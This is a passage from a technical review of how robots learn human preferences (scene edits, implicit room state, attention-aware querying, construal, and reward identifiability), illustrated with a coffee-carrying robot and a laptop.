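The likelihood helps only if the network can connect the change to the object that moved. In the earlier method, the network takes the robot's state and the objects' coordinates as input. To learn from a sliding laptop, that network would have to infer from a few traces that the relevant quantity is the gap between two sets of coordinates.

The most successful model Ngui and colleagues tried, the relational model, receives this information directly. It gets a short description of each object, including its position relative to the robot's hand, its distance, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The description also includes the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. Because positions are relative, sliding the laptop 30 centimetres to the left changes its description just as moving the hand 30 centimetres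 to the right would, so the same network can learn from both kinds of trace.

The network scores each object separately and then combines the scores:

combined score = τ × log Σ exp(score / τ)

The sum runs over all the objects, and τ is 0.5. Two further steps turn the result into a feature value between 0 and 1. The combined score stays close to the highest individual score. If the laptop scores 2 and the vase scores 0, the combined score is 2.01, and if both score 2, it is 2.35. Adding a few harmless objects to the table therefore makes little difference, and the model can handle any number of objects.

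Because the relational model scores objects one at a time, it can't represent a preference about two objects on the table, such as keeping an open cup away from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues also built graph models, which represent the hand and the objects as linked points and learn which relations matter. These models link objects to each other as well as to the hand, so they can represent an open cup standing beside a laptop.

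The graph model has two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph uses displacements at full size and passes information along the links twice, so that objects can affect each other before the model evaluates the hand's position. Large or distant objects can dominate its inputs. SoftGraph limits the size of each displacement and passes information once, which makes it less likely to use a large object, such as the table, as a substitute for absolute position. A network that measures everything from the table may learn to avoid the laptop's location and keep avoiding it after the laptop is gone.

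### What happened in the simulations

Ngui and colleagues tested these models in simulation, without participants, on three versions of the laptop task. They made the traces themselves, varied how many each model received, and trained with five random seeds for each number of traces. A model succeeded if it matched a feature they had defined in advance, with high values near the laptop and low values elsewhere.

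The evaluation used three metrics. Mean squared error measures how far the learned values are from the true ones. The area under the precision-recall curve shows how well the model identifies costly states, defined as those where the true feature is at least 0.4. Spearman correlation shows whether the model orders the states correctly, which it can do fairly well even when its values are wrong.

The first task had only a laptop to avoid. The second added an irrelevant cup beside the laptop, and the researchers moved the laptop to a new place for testing.

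| Model | Laptop alone, person moves arm | Laptop alone, person moves laptop | Laptop and cup, person moves arm | Laptop and cup, person moves laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | Learned the feature | Found only small areas over the laptop | Avoided the old location of both objects | Did not connect the feature to the laptop |
| Relational | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Avoided the old location of both objects | Learned roughly the right feature |
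| Graph | Learned the feature, with more traces | Avoided too wide an area | Avoided the old location of both objects | Avoided too wide an area |
| SoftGraph | Learned the feature | Avoided too wide an area | Avoided the old location of both objects | Avoided too wide an area |

When the laptop was the only object on the table, moving it had no advantage over moving the arm. The earlier method and both graph models did worse with edits, and only the relational model learned a consistent feature from both kinds of trace. If the person just wants the robot to avoid the laptop, moving the arm away from it is a good way to teach that.

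The main argument for edits comes from the second task. The relational model had the type of each object, but it needed data in which the laptop moved and the cup stayed where it was to infer that the laptop mattered and the cup didn't. Such data might also help with the problem Lourenço and colleagues studied, where a robot has to decide whether a feature should move with an object.

The graph models were overcautious with edits. A coffee robot with one of these features would stay away from the laptop, but it would also avoid places that the person doesn't mind. This would add a little time on an empty table, but on a crowded one the robot might find no acceptable path, and the person would have to correct it again.

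The third task, the open and closed cup test described earlier, is weaker evidence for edits than it may seem, because the researchers made the traces by moving the arm. They moved it away from the laptop while it held an open cup, then made an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup, which trained the model to give every state along the trace the same value. The "no preference" traces are useful because they let a person show that something doesn't matter.

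Only an edit can express a preference about two objects on the table, but none of the three tasks involved one. The model that learned best from edits can't represent such a preference, and the models that can represent it learned overly broad features. So it has not yet been shown that a robot can learn this kind of preference from edits.

### From a feature to how much it matters

Even with a perfect laptop feature, the robot would need the feature's weight to determine how far out of its way to go. These experiments didn't try to recover that weight.

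Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits could eventually supply the weights too. If a person stops as soon as the scene becomes acceptable, where they stop shows how much they value the preference relative to the effort of moving the object further.

For example, suppose the laptop starts 5 centimetres from the path, and the person moves it in steps of 5 centimetres that each take 1 unit of effort. Let w be the weight on closeness to the laptop. The first step is worth 0.30w, and the next four are worth 0.25w, 0.20w, 0.15w and 0.10w. If the person stops at 25 centimetres, they thought the fourth step was worth the effort and the fifth wasn't. So 0.15w is at least 1 and 0.10w is at most 1, which puts w between about 6.7 and 10.

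The robot can learn more from this than from a simple comparison, but it needs a good estimate of effort. If the laptop stopped at 25 centimetres because it reached the end of its charging cable, w could be much higher than 10. If the person moved it in one easy sweep without thinking about where to stop, w could be lower than 6.7. Recovering weights from edits is still a plan, so there are no results yet on how often people stop near the true boundary.

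### Evidence in a scene that nobody has just changed

A robot can also learn what people want from the way they have arranged a room. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. For example, people may not think to tell a robot not to knock over a vase that has always been standing. But if they have lived in the room for some time, its present state partly reflects what they want, so a robot can use it to infer what they left out.

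An edit shows the robot one change as it happens. With a room that people arranged earlier, the robot sees only the result and has to consider how it could have come about:

P(present state | reward) = Σ P(past behaviour | reward)

The sum covers every sequence of past actions that would have led to the present state. A reward becomes more likely if people pursuing it would often have left the room as the robot finds it.

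Suppose the coffee robot arrives to find rings from old cups all over the table except around the laptop. If the owner didn't care about the laptop, each cup would have had a 20% chance of leaving a ring near it, so the chance of a clean area after ten cups would be 11%. If the owner did care, a clean area would be almost certain. Starting from even odds, the robot should be about 90% sure that the owner keeps coffee away from the laptop.

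What the robot should infer depends on what it assumes about the past. If the owner has had only two cups of coffee at this table, an indifferent owner would have left the area clean 64% of the time, so the robot should be only 61% sure that the owner isn't indifferent. If someone put the laptop there this morning, the rings are no evidence about the laptop. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption explicit by considering the past from a specified time before the robot arrived. When the robot watches an edit being made, it has the advantage of knowing what the scene looked like before.

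Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small environments designed to show its properties. Their algorithm could infer both side effects to avoid and preferences about how to organise the environment. These tests were proofs of concept, and a real home would have many more objects and possible histories.

### Did the person move the laptop because of the coffee?

All these inferences assume that people arrange things the way they do because of the reward the robot is trying to learn. But people also move a laptop to make room for a plate, to plug it in, or because they put it on the same shelf at the end of every day.

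How much this matters depends on how often people would make the same change for other reasons. Suppose someone who wants to protect the laptop would make the change 60% of the time, and someone who doesn't mind the coffee would make it 6% of the time. If the probability that a person wants to protect the laptop starts at 50%, seeing them make the change raises it to 91%. If someone who doesn't mind the coffee would make the change 30% of the time, the probability rises only to 67%.

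Ngui and colleagues don't model these other reasons, but their procedure excludes some of them. Someone editing the scene to make a replayed motion acceptable is reacting to the robot and probably isn't tidying up. A robot that watched people go about their day and treated every moved object as a correction would not exclude those reasons.

Convenience can still affect the person's choices under this procedure. If a lamp and a laptop are both in the way, the person may move the lamp because it is lighter, even though they care more about the laptop. They may also put the laptop in the nearest free space, even if they don't especially like it there. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a related difficulty for robots that put objects away by observing how a user arranges them. Users often accept several places for the same object, so a robot shouldn't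 infer much from the one they happened to use.

A robot that tidies a room should learn its owner's habits. If the owner always puts the laptop on the left, the robot should do the same. For a robot that carries coffee, that habit is misleading, because the owner would have moved the laptop to the left whether or not a cup was about to pass over it.

Distrust of a robot can also look like a preference. Wang and colleagues found that a robot's record affects how readily people correct its motion. Its record may also affect how they edit a scene. Someone who has seen the robot drop a cup might clear the whole table before its next run. They would be responding to the robot's clumsiness, and might happily let a steadier robot carry coffee past their laptop.

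The robot could test some of these explanations by replaying a path that stays far from the laptop. If the person still moves the laptop, the coffee probably isn't the reason. If they move it only when the cup approaches, habit and tidiness become much less likely. The test wouldn't separate concern for the laptop from distrust of the robot, since neither would give the person a reason to move the laptop when the arm stayed away.

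The simulations can't show how common such motives are, because the researchers made each edit only to teach a particular feature. They plan a user study of how people naturally choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. To test the assumption about motives, the study would also need to ask people why they moved each object, or give them ordinary reasons, unrelated to the robot, to move things.

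## Telling indifference from inattention

A robot can have the right feature and still misjudge how much it matters. Suppose the coffee robot has a feature for distance from the laptop, and the person guides its arm across the table ten times. The cup stays level on almost every run, but it passes far from the laptop on some runs and right beside it on others. The person may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on not spilling the coffee.

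Corrections have the same problem. Someone who straightens a tilting cup and then lets it pass close to the laptop may be happy with the path, or may have been watching only the cup.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate them

The Boltzmann models in earlier sections used one β for everything the person does. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu give each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attends to that feature:

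P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

θ is a reward weight and φ is the total of a feature along the trajectory. Each β appears only multiplied by its own θ. That product is 0 for someone who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 3) but isn't thinking about it (β = 0), and also for someone who is paying full attention (β = 1) but doesn't care (θ = 0). The two people are equally likely to produce any given trajectory, so the robot can't tell them apart however many times it watches them.

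The robot can't determine the overall size of the weights with either a single β or separate βs, and it can compare the weights with each other only with a single β. Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming a single β, so they treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign of a low weight. If the person was only distracted, the robot wrongly concludes that laptops don't matter to them.

### Finding the neglected feature and asking about it

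Merker, Walker and Bobu's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), uses how much each feature varies across demonstrations to decide what to ask the person. The value of a feature people care about tends to stay similar when they attend to it and to vary when they ignore it.

For example, suppose each feature has only two values. The cup is level (1) or tilted (0), and the path is far from the laptop (1) or near it (0). In ten demonstrations, the cup is level nine times and the path is far five times. The sample variances are 0.10 for the cup and 0.28 for the path.

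Some features vary more than others whatever the person does, so the robot compares these figures with simulated demonstrations. The full method simulates people attending to each possible combination of features and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. For this example, suppose simulated people choose the better value 90% of the time when they attend to a feature and 50% of the time when they ignore it. A variance of 0.10 then has a probability of 39% for an attended feature and 2% for an ignored one. For a variance of 0.28, the probabilities are 0.15% and 25%.

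The robot multiplies these figures for each possible set of neglected features. If all four sets are equally likely at the start, the results are:

| Neglected features | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6% |
| Distance from the laptop | 94.6% |
| Cup angle | less than 0.1% |
| Both | 4.8% |

The robot picks the most likely set and tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," then asks for more demonstrations that focus on this feature. So far it has found only that the person didn't control the distance consistently, which is true of both an indifferent person and a distracted one. The new demonstrations are supposed to distinguish the two, because someone who cares should now steer clear of the laptop, while someone who doesn't should keep varying their distance from it.

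Suppose the person gives five more demonstrations. Four paths stay far from the laptop, but the cup is level in only three because the person is concentrating on the laptop. In this two-valued example, with β = 1, the estimated weight is the logarithm of the ratio of better choices to worse ones.

| | Cup level | Path far from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| First ten demonstrations | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
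| Five after the question | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Weight from all 15 together | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Weight from attended demonstrations only | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Pooling the data underestimates both weights because each set includes a feature the person was ignoring. ASQ gives the neglected feature a low β in the first set and a high β in the second, and does the reverse for the other features. The last row shows the extreme case, with a low β of 0 and a high β of 1. The full method tunes both values on simulated feedback.

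Variance is an imperfect guide to attention. Someone who is happy with any distance over 30 centimetres may let the cup pass at 35 on one run and 80 on the next while watching the laptop the whole time. In that case, the robot only asks an unnecessary question. The opposite mistake is worse. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, its distance from the cup may hardly vary even though nobody is thinking about it, and the robot may never ask.

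The robot also needs to avoid asking about every object on the table. It uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and drops the features the model rejects. This saves people from questions about forks and apples. But the robot won't ask about the apple even if a person has an unusual reason to protect it, because the filter treats them as indifferent.

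### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

In the simulations, an arm with seven joints carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The researchers took the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them by the true reward.

When the teacher had ignored one feature, ASQ did better than asking about random features, regardless of which one the teacher had ignored. When the teacher had ignored two, its advantage depended on which two. Ignoring a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in the other three respects also tended to stay low. These results are a best case, because the simulated teachers followed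 the same model of attention that ASQ assumes.

The researchers then ran a study in which 12 people taught a real Franka arm. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first showed the path it estimated was best. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person taught two tasks under every condition, giving three demonstrations per task. The earlier demonstrations had neglected distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. These earlier demonstrations were a fixed set, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the robot's questions but not the detection step.

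On a normalised scale, the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories rose by 0.021 with explanations, but fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after rollouts. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, and most of it seems to come from weighting the old and new demonstrations with separate βs, which the researchers did only in the explanation condition. When they removed the separate βs, the reward in that condition also fell, by 0.017, and when they used separate βs in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

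The explanation is still useful. The robot can justify the weighting only if it knows what the person was attending to, and naming a feature gives it good grounds to assume they attended to that feature. After explanations, participants said they had emphasised the named feature in 23 of 24 cases. After rollouts, they said they had emphasised only other features in 9 of 24. Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, though, and five participants preferred them, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. One who liked rollouts found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which is close to giving a correction.

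Naming the feature also left room for misunderstanding. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than in the other conditions. Others moved as far away as they could. The spread between people in the laptop task rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with explanations, even though everyone was now thinking about the laptop. This doesn't contradict ASQ's main assumption, because ASQ looks for variation within one person's demonstrations. But a robot that pooled demonstrations from a household could easily mistake disagreement for inattention.

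### Acting on a simplified picture of the task

People can also pay attention and still misunderstand the situation. Suppose the person doesn't know that the laptop is under a newspaper, and they guide the cup straight over the newspaper every time. Their path hardly varies, so ASQ might well treat it as carefully chosen.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this kind of mistake. They use the word "construal" for the simplified picture of a task that a person plans with. Standard IRL assumes that the person plans with the true picture. Their alternative infers the reward and the construal together:

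P(reward, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

In the newspaper example, suppose people who know about the laptop and care about it go over it 10% of the time, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the person caring. If it assumes they know about the laptop, seeing them go over it lowers that probability to 14%. If it assigns only a 50% probability to their knowing, the probability that they care falls to 37%.

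The experiment used small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue notches that people could walk through. Anyone who didn't notice the notches would treat the whole block as a wall. In two of the three mazes, this made the pink goal seem impossible to reach, so a person who preferred pink but missed the notches went to yellow twice and pink once.

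The reward-only model inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink, because the person had gone to pink the one time they thought they could. Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same paths.

| Person in the maze | Share of participants who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
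| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model. Each correlation rests on just four scenarios, so the hard case largely accounts for the gap. Participants also read in the instructions that people might not be paying attention to the notches, and that everyone would pick their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The researchers similarly gave the joint model the possible construals in advance, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out what the person might have overlooked.

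### What has followed

The position paper *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to AI systems in general. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) made more concrete progress by reversing the problem. It assumes that the reward is known and infers what the person tends to ignore.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' simulated drivers ignored ice on the road. They tried to explain its behaviour with standard IRL by adding a reward for driving on ice. The best fit was noisier than the original driver and largely avoided one of the two icy patches, though the driver had crossed both about equally often. Ignoring ice and liking ice lead to different behaviour, so this kind of inattention can leave evidence that a simple change in β would not.

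The method estimated a bias towards ignoring ice or traffic cones quite well, but it had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the simulated drivers usually attended to them whatever their bias. All the behaviour was simulated, even in the scenes taken from real traffic. Inferring reward and attention together remains future work.

Both methods also assume that a person settles on one simplified picture before acting. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, with a model that builds the picture during planning. In two experiments where people had to move a mouse over hidden objects to see them, the model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people looked at, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier model. A robot may therefore have to infer what the person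 had noticed by a particular moment.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) follow up on ASQ in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They argue that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to give them. Their new robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. It then picks the comparisons that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

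After five questions in simulation, this robot scored 13.0% higher than one that kept all its original estimates. In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading estimates and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and the two worked best together. But asking people to consider only the laptop gives the robot no information about how to balance it against everything else. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. One participant similarly wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

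### Does the question create the concern?

Someone who has never thought about coffee near their laptop might start to worry when a robot asks about it. If they then steer around the laptop, ASQ treats this as a preference they had all along. The question has raised the product βθ, and ASQ assumes that only β, the person's attention, has changed. But an increase in θ, the preference itself, would produce the same demonstrations.

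*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues generally that eliciting preferences also helps to form them. There is some evidence that questions change behaviour, though the average effect is small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A 2020 review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found 0.14 for students and 0.05 for other people. These studies mostly concern familiar activities such as giving blood. An ASQ question concerns something the person may never have considered, and an instruction to focus on it follows immediately, so it could easily have a larger effect in the short term.

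Sometimes a person may not have a preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the study doesn't show how many of these preferences would have lasted.

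In the two user studies of robots, the researchers told all the participants to keep the cup away from the laptop. This was a sensible way to test whether naming a feature directs attention, but it gave everyone the concern before the robot asked about it, so nobody was free to be indifferent. The studies therefore can't show whether the robot's question would create a concern, or whether the robot would correctly leave an indifferent person's weight near zero.

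A better test would give people no instructions about the laptop. The robot could ask some of them about the laptop, some about an irrelevant fork, and some about nothing. Researchers could then watch what they corrected a week later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that genuine preferences tend to last, survive changes of wording and predict what people do. If people who were asked about the fork steer the arm around it that day but ignore it a week later, they were probably just being cooperative. If people who were asked about the laptop still push the arm away from it a week later, the robot should respect that, even if its question first gave them the idea.

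The wording could also be more neutral. "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" implies that the distance needs handling. *Robots That Know What to Ask* proposes first asking whether the feature matters, so that the person could say no before having to demonstrate anything. This could make a difference, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can reply "I don't know".

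## What corrections leave undetermined

Suppose the coffee robot has every feature it needs, and the person pays full attention whenever it moves. Even then, unlimited corrections may not show exactly what the person values, because different explanations can predict the same pushes. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data only if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every alternative.

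### Different rewards, same behaviour

Doubling every reward leaves the best path unchanged, so a robot with the wrong reward scale still behaves correctly. The error matters only when the robot has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every step also leaves the ranking of runs unchanged, as long as all runs have the same number of steps. If their lengths differ, it can change the ranking. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and delivering the coffee adds 10, so a five-step run totals 5 and an eight-step run totals 2. Adding 2 to every step raises the totals to 15 and 18, which makes the longer run the better one.

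Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of every step:

new reward = old reward + γh(next state) − h(current state)

The robot gains reward when it enters a state with high potential and loses the same amount when it leaves. Final states have a potential of zero, so over a complete run these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. The total reward of every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of those runs stays the same.

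For example, suppose the space above the laptop has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 1.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to bare table | 0 | 0 |
| Bare table to goal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total for the detour** | **3** | **3** |
| Start to above the laptop | −2 | 3 |
| Above the laptop to goal | 3 | −2 |
| **Total for the straight path** | **1** | **1** |

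Anyone reading the shaped reward might think the person enjoys having coffee above their laptop. The robot would still take the detour.

Another ambiguity can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose the robot spills the coffee half the time when it moves fast, and the person's reward for a spill is −10, so moving fast has an average reward of −5. A reward of 0 for a spill and −10 for a clean fast delivery has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If a lid on the cup then reduces the risk of a spill to 10%, the average for moving fast becomes −1 under the true reward but −9 under the other. A robot that learned the other reward will move slowly for no reason.

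Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the average reward the robot expects from it could be anything. The proof lets the reward depend on each step's outcome in any way. A single weight on spilled coffee leaves less room for error, because the same weight has to fit the person's reaction to every spill.

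### Which data remove which ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues also work out what would stay ambiguous even with unlimited data of various kinds, assuming people behave exactly as the robot's model predicts.

| Data | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same best actions |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, with β known | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
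| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of runs | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two fragments | The overall scale and the rewards of impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a person's values than noiseless ones. With β = 1, someone who picks the detour 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the straight path, and someone who picks it 95% of the time values it about 3 units more. Someone who never makes a mistake would pick it every time in both cases, so their choices would show only that they prefer the detour. But the size of the preference can be inferred from noisy choices only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and they answer the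 same question many times.

If a robot treats each correction as a comparison between a complete planned path and a complete corrected one, both paths start in the same place, so potential-based shaping cancels out of every comparison. More corrections of this kind therefore can't determine which shaping term, if any, is part of the person's reward function.

Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter in practice, because the robot only needs a reward that leads to the right behaviour. In a fixed environment, almost every kind of data in the table is enough to infer one. Noiseless comparisons are the exception when outcomes are uncertain. If the person ranks a wide detour above a narrow one and a narrow one above a spill, the ranking doesn't show whether to take the narrow detour or to try for the wide one at some risk of a spill.

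### More corrections or more tables?

Combining two kinds of feedback reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other does not. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can help even when the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features. Suppose the laptop is at the left of the table and the edge is at the right, so moving the cup away from the laptop brings it closer to the edge by the same amount. One person has a weight of 3 on distance from the laptop and 1 on distance from the edge, so moving the cup one unit to the right is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to them. Another person doesn't care about the laptop and likes having the cup near the edge,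 with weights of 0 and −2. The same move is also worth 2 to them, so the two people would give identical corrections on this table, no matter how many they gave.

On a second table, the laptop is right beside the edge, and the arm can move away from both at once. That move is worth 4 to the first person and −2 to the second, so a correction here can distinguish between them.

Larian and colleagues prove that if the paths available in an environment never differ along some combination of features, no amount of feedback there can determine the weights along that combination. Feedback from an environment where paths do differ along it can rule out some of the remaining candidate weights. In small grid worlds with two features, they found that some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin range and others left a wide one.

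They also compare corrections with other feedback. With unlimited data, comparisons leave less ambiguity than corrections, because a person can compare runs that start in different places. A correction can't show whether the person would rather have the robot start from the kitchen or from the window. (The proof assumes that there are at least two possible starting points and that corrections don't already imply the missing rankings.)

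The order was different when Larian and colleagues gave a learner in one grid world only 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and further corrections soon helped little. This seems to conflict with Mehta and Losey's simulation, where six corrections taught a robot more than six demonstrations, but those corrections responded to what the robot had just learned rather than being chosen at random. Larian and colleagues also assume that every demonstration is perfect, which lets the learner rule out many alternatives at once.

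Their main experiments used two sets of 50 simulated environments, one of plain grids and one of grids with lava to avoid. Ten environments in each set were reserved for testing. A teacher who knew the true reward first picked the environments that would reveal the most about the weights, then picked the feedback to give in each. The rewards learned from this feedback led to zero or nearly zero regret in the test environments, while those learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to noticeably more.

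The teacher used about seven environments in each set when it gave only corrections. Random teaching used about as many (7.7 and 7.0), so the teacher's advantage came mostly from which environments and corrections it chose. A real person doesn't know their own weights as numbers and can't plan corrections this carefully.

### Values and ways of planning

Using a different table can't resolve every ambiguity, because the robot also has to assume something about how the person's values lead to their actions, and it never observes this directly.

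Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the policy, which many combinations of planner and reward could have produced. Here are four explanations of someone who always pushes the cup away from their laptop:

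| What they value | How they choose |
|---|---|
| A dry laptop | They do what serves their values best |
| A wet laptop | They do what serves their values worst |
| Nothing | They push the cup away whatever they value |
| The act of pushing the cup away | They take whatever is most rewarding right now |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they fit the behaviour perfectly. Even if the robot knew what the person would do in every possible situation, it could still adjust each explanation to match. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If the robot can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

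Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists often deal with this sort of problem, makes it worse here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination of planner and reward that fits the person contains enough information to work out their policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. "They value nothing and follow this policy" is only slightly longer than the policy, which makes it one of the simplest possible explanations.

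A realistic explanation has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and this takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, and the realistic explanation needs 20 more bits than the absurd one, it starts out about a million times less likely.

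The explanation with reversed values is about as complex as the realistic one, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. A robot that favors simpler explanations therefore has little reason to think that people want a dry laptop rather than a wet one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, citing evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions.

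### Are modest assumptions enough?

Every method in the earlier sections avoids this problem by assuming something about the planner. The Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes someone who always does the opposite of what they want. Losey and colleagues' assumption that the corrected path is better than the robot's planned path does the same. These assumptions are plausible, but the robot can't check them from corrections alone.

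Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions. If researchers could find a minimal set of these assumptions, a robot might be able to learn the rest from data.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described one attempt in a podcast interview with Filan. Shah and colleagues simulated biased people in small grid worlds. Some were overconfident or underconfident, some were short-sighted, and some gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Their method inferred the rewards while a neural network learned the planner. With no further assumptions, a robot that acted on the learned rewards earned about zero on average, as it would have with a random reward.

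The researchers then tried two assumptions. In one version, the network started as a near-perfect planner and adjusted to fit the behaviour. In the other, they supplied the true rewards for half of the tasks, so the network could learn the biases from those tasks and apply them to the rest. Both versions did slightly better than assuming that people were perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. Supplying the rewards was only slightly better on average than starting from a near-perfect planner.

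Even these modest gains depended on a comparison that favored learning people's biases. For consistency, the researchers trained a network to imitate the Boltzmann model, which introduced errors that using the model directly would have avoided. Modest assumptions are therefore enough to avoid the impossibility result, but it is less clear that learning people's biases is worth the effort. The approach also assumes that a person plans the same way across tasks, which may not be true of someone who is still learning.

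With a real person, researchers can sometimes set the reward themselves. In the interview, Filan points out that economists do this by paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning. For the coffee robot, researchers could ask the person to steer the cup along a marked line and record how their pushes differ from the line. If the person always pushes too far left, the robot can allow for this when later interpreting pushes near the laptop.

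### Mistakes about knowledge and options

A planner can be almost right and still lead to the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew about the closing time will conclude that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who keeps forgetting their password might seem to enjoy resetting it. An observer who wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action may also infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it.

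Procrastination causes a similar mistake. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The reward for finishing falls slightly each day, so a perfectly rational person would do the task immediately or not at all. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally did the task, the model attributed her whole history to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed for the possibility that Alice overvalues the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

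Someone might put off correcting the coffee robot in the same way. If they let it pass too close to the laptop on eight mornings and correct it on the ninth, a robot with the first kind of model would grow more certain over the first eight that they didn't mind.

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. Some misspecification is therefore unavoidable, and the important question is how badly it distorts the inferred reward.

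### What the person thinks the robot is doing

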